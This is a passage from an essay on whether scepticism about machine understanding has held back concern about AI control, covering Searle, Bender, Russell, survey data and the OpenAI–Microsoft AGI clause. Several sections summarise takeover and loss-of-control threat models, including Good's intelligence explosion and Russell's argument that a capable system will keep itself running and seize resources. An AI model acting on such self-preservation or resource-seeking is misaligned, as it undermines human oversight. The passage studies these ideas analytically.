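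For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Members of the public recruited for a 90-minute session probably could not supply the human baseline for either.

The two replacement tests extended the ARC series by about 21 months, from o3's result in December 2024 to Astra's in September 2026. No company is known to have tied a safeguard to ARC or to Winograd schemas, so the extension did not delay any safety measure.

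## Whether doubts about machine understanding have held back concern about control

Redefining understanding could delay safety measures even when no company has tied a safeguard to a test. This would happen only if people believed that a machine must understand to be dangerous and also raised their standard for understanding as machines improved. Many well-known writers have done one or the other, but it is hard to find anyone who has done both.

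### Early warnings about control

Turing warned about thinking machines twice in 1951. In a Manchester lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he predicted that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In a second talk, which Wilks (2019) quotes, he imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but added that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He didn't need anyone to agree on what thinking is, because he had already replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game about behaviour.

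Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued for concern about control on grounds that did not depend on whether machines understand anything. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed machines that learn to play games, such as a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM. A machine that learns can adopt strategies its maker did not foresee. It may also act too fast for people to notice a mistake in time to intervene. People therefore have to be sure in advance that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". Wiener compared people who use such machines to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a mindless broom to fetch water and can't stop it from flooding the house.

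I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described it as one that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected the machine to need some physical embodiment of meaning, but he treated that as an engineering problem.

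These warnings led to no known restrictions on computers. This was probably because the machines of 1965 could do so little that there was nothing to restrict, rather than because people had raised the standard for what counts as understanding.

### The Chinese room and the octopus

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook that tells him which symbols to hand back based only on their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, as in Schank's programs, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Even if he became so good at this that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, he still wouldn't understand a word of the story. A computer running Schank's program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it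 doesn't understand the story either. He puts its understanding at zero, the same as an adding machine's, rather than treating it as partial, like his own understanding of German.

The main reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. The man then contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that a second system in the man's head understands Chinese without his knowing it. Searle objects that the only evidence for this second system is its right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. The objection is fair, but Searle has a similar problem. His evidence that nothing in the room understands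 Chinese is that the man doesn't, which is decisive only for someone who already thinks that any understanding in the room would have to be the man's.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that learns only from text cannot learn this relation because it has access only to the expressions.

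They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can send back congratulations because the other islander used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what the words refer to.

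*Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) replies that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a system can learn such relations from text. Most people, for example, know about quarks only from what they have read or heard. Bender and Koller could answer that these people already had a language connected to the world and used it to learn about things like quarks.

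The octopus argument has held up less well as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on OpenAI's GPT-2 and got useless replies, but current chatbots give sensible ones. Developers now also train many models on images and people's ratings of answers, so an argument about learning from text alone does not apply to those models.

Neither Searle nor Bender has raised the standard for understanding as systems improved, so their scepticism, right or wrong, is not an instance of the AI effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think, "now or in the future". In 1980 he assumed that a computer's answers were perfect and said that this would not be enough for understanding. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the models behind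 today's chatbots are more complex than ELIZA but are still "only manipulating linguistic form".

### From "it doesn't understand" to "it isn't dangerous"

Samuel, whose draughts program had worried Wiener, published a reply within months, subtitled *A Refutation*. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", that its apparent intentions are really its programmer's, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He gave his denial that a machine has a mind as a direct reason not to fear it.

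Searle made a similar argument in 2014, when he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the main steps. Searle argued that the fear of a malicious machine destroying us requires the malice to be real, that real malice requires consciousness, and that computers have none. He concluded that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up to kill us, all by themselves, "is not a real danger", though he accepted that a person could program robots to kill. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) opens by observing that Searle "wants to reassure us".

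The same MIRI essay quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose advice in 2014 was "relax everybody". He argued that people who worried were confusing recent progress in one part of AI with the far harder task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". He thought that, with great luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years, and that robots using it would be useful tools.

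In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that the field needed at least a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before anyone urgently worked out how to control AI much smarter than people. He has said that current systems lack lasting memory, an understanding of the physical world, and the ability to reason and plan. This is the clearest example of an influential person using machines' lack of understanding as a reason to wait. It is also the example in which the standard could most easily shift, because he named no test for whether a machine is smarter than a cat.

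Mitchell offered a more careful version in 2021. She objected to scenarios such as one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent machine is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to eliminate people. Mitchell doubts that a machine could be so brilliant and yet have no common sense, since human intelligence seems to be closely tied to emotions, desires and everyday knowledge. If she is right, a machine capable of outwitting humanity would also understand what people had meant by the instruction.

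Some arguments against alarm do not depend on doubting machine understanding. The introduction to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, quotes him as saying that the lust for power comes from natural selection in one species of primate and is not an inevitable feature of intelligent systems. Someone could find this argument reassuring even if they accepted that a machine understands everything.

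Prominent people have argued for more than sixty years that machines pose no danger because they lack understanding, and some readers very likely believed them. But Samuel and Searle did not change their standard to keep machines below it. If their arguments held back concern, it was because of a fixed belief about machines, which a better score on a reading test would not have changed.

### Why competence may be enough

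Russell had already answered this argument. In a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, he wrote that the main concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A machine whose objective depends on only some of the things it can change will often push the others to extreme values if doing so helps even slightly.

A controller that cools a data centre might have a single objective, to minimise the electricity bill. It can vary the speed of the fans and the amount of water it pumps from a river. If every extra thousand litres saves a little electricity, the best setting is to pump as much as possible, even if the river runs dry. The harm to the fish would come from leaving the river out of the objective, not from any malice in the controller.

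Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system, whatever its task, will try to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help it succeed. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise takes no position on consciousness. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, told the US Senate in July 2023 that the risk depends on who has access to powerful systems, whether the systems' goals match ours, how intellectually powerful they are, and what they can do in the world. He did not list inner experience as a factor.

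Searle's own thought experiment suggests that a machine could be dangerous without understanding anything. He stipulated that the man in the Chinese room would give answers as good as a native speaker's. If someone outside asked, in Chinese, how to break into a power station's computers, the answer would work as well as an expert's. Searle can reply that neither the man nor the room means any harm, but people lose to chess programs that have no real wish to win. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also challenges Searle's inference from the Chinese room to a conclusion about safety.

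None of this answers Mitchell's objection, because she doubts that a machine without common sense could be so competent. Goldstein and Stanovsky distinguish functional understanding from conscious understanding. A machine that lacks functional understanding of a task will do it badly, which is a good reason to think it can't yet seize control by doing that task, though it may still cause accidents. A lack of conscious understanding is not a reason to think this. Tests can settle doubts about functional understanding, but not about conscious understanding.

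### Bender and Hanna on accountability

Bender's conclusion differs from Searle's. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call AGI a vague term that helps technology companies avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. They argue that people who fear AGI, like those who promise it, direct attention towards an imaginary machine and away from the people already responsible for real problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who suggested that we need not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 but the Senate later removed.

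Bender asks for more safeguards because she denies that machines understand. She cites Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, who warned in 1976 that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them "tasks that demand wisdom". She also draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who gave four reasons it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a computer's decisions. Many people help build and use the software, licences disclaim liability, people accept bugs as normal, and it is convenient to blame the computer. Bender wants developers to test such systems rigorously, even "severely", before anyone uses them.

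Many of the same measures would appeal to someone worried about control, including testing before release and a named person with the power to overrule the machine. But while Bender and Hanna's position raises concern about some risks, it lowers concern about a superintelligent machine escaping human control, because they regard such a machine as a myth. A government that took their advice would probably spend little on preventing that escape.

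*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) directly tested the claim that talk of distant dangers distracts people from present ones. It reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about catastrophe from AI, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. That counts against distraction among the public, but the experiments did not test whether legislators with limited time, or companies with something to hide, behave in the same way.

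### Experiments on minds and danger

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published the closest thing to a laboratory test of the AI effect. They had 200 people rate how capable humans and AI are of each of 20 human attributes. Ten of these, such as using logic and language, were shared with AI, while the other ten, such as having beliefs, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

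Across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, Santoro and Monin report that people gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes after reading about AI or, in a later experiment, after merely being told that AI was improving. Their summary gives the direction of the shift but not its size. They collected the data before ChatGPT appeared.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes shared with AI, but readers of the AI article did not rate logic or language as less important. This differs from the AI effect as Tesler described it, because participants still counted the old abilities while giving more weight to others. They were also rating what makes someone human, not what counts as understanding, and the reported results do not link the ratings to fear of AI.

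*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tested whether believing that a machine has a mind makes people more afraid. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these capacities. Everyone then rated how harmful AI in general might be and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI.

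| Experiment | Participants | Corion's varied traits | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | Higher (*d* = 0.28) | No clear change |
| 2 | 256 | Sentience | Higher (*d* = 0.32) | Higher (*d* = 0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | Both | Higher with autonomy only | Slightly lower with sentience |
| 4 | 1,451 | Both | Higher with autonomy only | No clear change |

The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The *d* of 0.28 in the first experiment is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Autonomy explained about 1 per cent of the variation in perceived harm in the third experiment and about 0.3 per cent in the fourth.

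These effects are much smaller than the change in belief that produced them. In the second experiment, describing Corion as sentient raised participants' ratings of its mind by more than two standard deviations, but raised perceived harm by only a third of one. In the two larger experiments, sentience had no detectable effect on perceived harm. People who thought AI more harmful tended to support bans, but changing what they believed about Corion's mind had no consistent effect on that support. Persuading people that a machine has no feelings therefore probably doesn't change their views on policy much either.

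The results from Pauketat and colleagues call for caution because they described one invented assistant and then asked about AI in general, and a short description has less influence than years of news. They also varied autonomy and feeling, whereas the disputes over SQuAD and Winograd schemas were about understanding language. Autonomy was the trait that raised perceived harm every time, which fits Russell's view that the danger lies in what a machine does.

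Ordinary people's beliefs are consistent with this. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, and on average they rated AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in the ability to plan and act. They rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla as morally responsible for harm as they would a chimpanzee.

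### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version, because it was worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because fluent text could do harm even if the model that wrote it had a poor grasp of the world. The company did not claim that GPT-2 understood what it wrote, and said in its announcement that the model sometimes described fires burning under water. GPT-2 also failed Bender and Koller's bear question the following year. When OpenAI withheld the model, several researchers objected that the company was exaggerating the danger and making the model harder to study.

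The decision to release the full model did not depend on a new definition of understanding either. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell University had also found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the August version, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. Both reasons concerned the model's effects on people, which OpenAI could have misjudged even if it was right about the model's understanding. OpenAI feared misuse by people more than losing control of the model, so the example is limited as evidence about concern over control. But it is one of the few early cases in which a company delayed a release on safety grounds, and doubts about understanding did not prevent the delay.

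### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter is the best candidate for someone whose shifting standard did hold back his concern. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. In February 1996, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought." He now realised that it didn't, and explained that a machine could bypass deep thinking at chess much as a plane flies without flapping its wings. He had set the standard himself, and he gave his reason for dropping it only once a machine was about to meet it. This is a much clearer instance of the AI effect than most, by the checks used for chess and the Turing test.

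He remained sceptical for another quarter of a century. In the Economist in June 2022, he reported asking GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. The model answered October 2016. He called such replies "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

About a year later, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He now expected machines to eclipse people soon, and he thought about it almost every day. He had become more alarmed as his estimate of what machines could do rose, which is what we would expect if his doubts had been keeping him calm.

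Two facts complicate this account. Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former doctoral student, writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified of AI. His main fear then was not losing control of it but finding that simple tricks were enough for music and thought, which would make human minds seem shallow. And in July 2023, the month after the interview, he published an essay in the Atlantic that scorned GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice. He still found its prose hollow while fearing the technology, which suggests that his alarm came more from the speed of progress than from a belief that GPT-4 understood things as he did. His years of calm delayed only his own warnings, since no company or government had been waiting for his verdict.

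### What surveys show

Specialists are far more evenly divided over machine understanding than public arguments suggest. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language models. About 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. About 36 per cent thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. At least 15 per cent therefore accepted that machine understanding was possible but did not find such a catastrophe plausible, so accepting the possibility of understanding is evidently not enough to cause alarm.

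AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked AI researchers similar questions several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the latest of the surveys discussed below.

| Survey | Even chance that machines outperform people at every task | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | Want more priority for safety research |
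|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | By 2061 | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | By 2060 | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | By 2047 | 5% | 70% |

Researchers' concern did not grow as their doubts about machine ability faded, which it should have done if those doubts were holding it back. Between 2016 and 2022, many more researchers came to want greater priority for safety, while their forecasts of ability hardly changed. Then the forecast dates moved 13 years earlier in a single year, and both measures of concern hardly changed. Different people answered each time, and a median can hide large changes among the most worried, but researchers' beliefs about ability and danger seem to have changed largely independently.

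The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023, in the first of these polls after ChatGPT's release, and was 50 per cent in 2025. A visible jump in ability thus brought more concern, whereas the AI effect would predict indifference. Pew's question doesn't show why concern then levelled off. People may have begun to discount each new model, they may have grown used to AI, or everyone inclined to worry may already have been worrying.

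Concern about AI in daily life also differs from concern about control. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) concludes from earlier research that most people worry more about concrete problems such as job losses than about threats to human existence. They still take the larger threats seriously when asked. Pauketat and colleagues cite a representative 2023 survey in which 48 per cent of American adults agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

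That figure comes from a survey begun in 2021 and described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In 2023 the median respondent expected AGI within two years and sentient AI within five, and 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than people. Respondents gave up nothing by supporting a ban in a questionnaire, and support might fall if people had to give up products they use. Still, a majority of Americans said they wanted a far stricter measure than any the US government has adopted. Public disbelief in what machines could do is therefore unlikely to explain why there is no such ban.

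## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had an agreement under which Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both companies had a financial stake in how AGI was defined. They changed the terms several times, and it is usually clear which of them would have gained from an early declaration of AGI, so this case is easier to follow than most disputes about machine intelligence.

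### From the charter to the expert panel

In April 2018 OpenAI published its charter, which sets out the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is based on performance and does not mention understanding or experience. Among other things, it does not specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, the hours people work or the wages they earn. A system that outperformed people in 60 per cent of occupations would not qualify under a wage-based reading if those occupations accounted for only 40 per cent of wages.

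Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Excluding AGI from the license was OpenAI's idea, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The 36-page contract became public only during Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract's definition of AGI matches the one in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

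According to OpenAI's own account of its structure, quoted in Fanatical Futurist (2023), the six directors of its nonprofit board would decide whether a system was AGI. Microsoft's licences would not cover any system they decided was AGI. The board did not have to run any particular test or consult outsiders, even though OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration.

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that set a much more specific condition. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to outperform people at most valuable work and be able to earn that money. Microsoft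 was one of those investors, so it would have kept its rights until OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay it in full.

The required sum may also have been rising. California Insider reports evidence from the Musk trial that Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion investment was $92 billion in January 2023. From 2025 the target was to grow by 20 per cent a year, plus inflation, until Microsoft had received it. Four such increases would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation (92 × 1.2⁴). If the profit test was tied to what investors were due, as The Information's report implies, the standard for AGI would have risen each year without anyone rewriting it.

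By 2025 the companies were arguing openly. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises reports that OpenAI executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in February that a company awarding itself an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He had a financial interest in a late declaration, but his point was fair regardless. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration because only OpenAI could make one.

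OpenAI and Microsoft signed new terms in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, including the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI would still benefit from declaring AGI early, but its declaration would no longer be binding without the panel's verification.

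According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August, The Decoder notes, about two months before he agreed to a process for verifying it.

### How the clause ended

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. They did not publish the definition. OpenAI was announcing new funding and a partnership with Amazon, and the two companies wanted to show that their own agreement still held.

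Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the arrangement. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

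Cloud computing seems to have mattered more to the renegotiation than any machine's abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that the companies renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Under the new deal, OpenAI could use any cloud provider, and the amount it owed Microsoft was capped. Microsoft secured payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI 20 per cent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models.

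| Terms | Who decided | What counted as AGI | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Not stated | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No contract yet | No contract yet |
| Contract, 2019 | OpenAI's board, by its later account | The charter's definition | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Agreement of 2023, as reported | OpenAI | The same, plus the ability to earn about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft |
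| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Undisclosed | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Neither | Neither |

The changes do not follow the pattern of the AI effect. When the companies added the profit test in 2023, neither said that a machine had met the original definition, and both had an obvious commercial reason to want a figure in the contract. Their reason for later dropping the clause was not that a machine had passed the test.

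### What the clause had to do with safety

None of the published or reported terms tied AGI to testing a model, guarding it more closely or delaying its release, apart from an undefined mention of "safety guardrails" in October 2025. A declaration of AGI would mainly have changed who could sell the technology and who had to pay. The October 2025 terms limited how much computing Microsoft could use if it built AGI from OpenAI's technology before any declaration. Although this resembles a safety rule, it restricted only a commercial rival, and the limit was far above the size of any system then in use.

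The original exception may have had a safety purpose, since it would have left a nonprofit board free to decide what to do with AGI without owing the technology to an investor. In 2023, OpenAI made a similar argument for its cap on investors' returns, which it said would reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. But keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence would not have stopped OpenAI from selling it, so the protection depended entirely on the board's judgement.

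The more important change for safety came in October 2025, six months before the clause ended, when OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. The extension included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not say what the guardrails would be. From then on, declaring AGI could no longer deny Microsoft access to an AGI model. The AGI exception may already have been weak, since The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030.

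### The promise to stop competing

The charter contains a separate promise that does concern safety. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

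This is an early if-then commitment, and it is unusually demanding because few companies promise to stop competing when they might still win. But its trigger is a forecast rather than a test result, and the forecast depends on what AGI means. For example, a rival might be very likely to have a system next year that outperforms people at most office work, but unlikely to have one that makes $100 billion within a decade. The trigger would then have been reached if AGI means the first kind of system, but not if it means the second. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious and whether it was ahead.

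It is unclear whether the promise still holds. On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work without repeating the promise or mentioning the charter. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Yet the charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June, and it still contained the promise. Altman also wrote that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, and his post doesn't announce that it has withdrawn the promise.

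Altman's post contains a looser replacement for the 2018 promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This covers more situations than the old promise and allows for a pause, but it does not specify a trigger or require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never formally cancelled the 2018 promise, but a rival or a government would be unwise to rely on it.

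### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the April terms. Brockman told reporters at a briefing, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

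A year earlier, the same words from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would have sounded like a move against Microsoft. Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term, with no downside to using it. The timing fits that view, but Astra was also far more capable than the models of 2025, so the end of the clause may not be what changed Brockman's mind.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more. This was his second such declaration of the year, after one in which he cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, 2026). *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that investors were unmoved.

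On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang announced AGI and offered to speed things up. His response doesn't fit the view that people stay calm because they deny that machines are intelligent, which would lead us to expect those who announce AGI to be among the most alarmed.

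### Checking the claim against proposed tests

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper finds that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game; the Lovelace test, in which a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs people are paid to do.

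The evidence is patchy. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. The available scores varied widely: 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Without human scores on the same tasks, these results can't show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's charter.

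The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The society counts this as evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do, but counts only part of it as evidence about Astra.

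One of the society's standards comes from a bet that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They chose ten tasks and agreed that a system able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Seven of the tasks are:

- follow a new film and know when to laugh
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
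- write short biographies without making things up
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from an ordinary description
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each with little or no human help. A system that did all seven tasks apart from these three would still be one short, so it would have to match the best people in the world at something, and few people would pass the same test.

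Within hours of Huang's announcement, Marcus replied that it contained "no evidence and no definitions", and referred to these tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, because he had also helped to write a definition that is easier to meet, published in October 2025, which requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult.

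The accusation is partly right. Marcus did not invent a harder standard after a machine had passed, because the bet is older than both Astra and the easier definition. But he had endorsed two standards, and he used the harder one when somebody claimed success. The harder standard also suits his purpose badly, because he and Brundage offered completing eight tasks as strong evidence that a system is general, and a system that completes only seven may be general too.

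### Definitions that move down

Definitions of AGI have also become easier to satisfy. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the leading laboratories have lately been trying to erase the distinction between machines and humans. This reverses the AI effect, and the companies have an incentive to do it because claiming to have reached AGI attracts customers and investors.

OpenAI's wording has become looser since its charter, which defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the company's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify any work a system must be able to do. Press paraphrases also differ. In October 2025 Fortune wrote of "most economically-valuable cognitive tasks", which leaves out plumbing and nursing.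 In September 2026 Fortune (2026) wrote of "all economically valuable work", which would require a system to do both.

The best-known claim that AGI had already arrived dates back to 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that then-current language models were AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He considers language special because predicting the next word well requires knowing a lot about the world, and because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended set of tasks.

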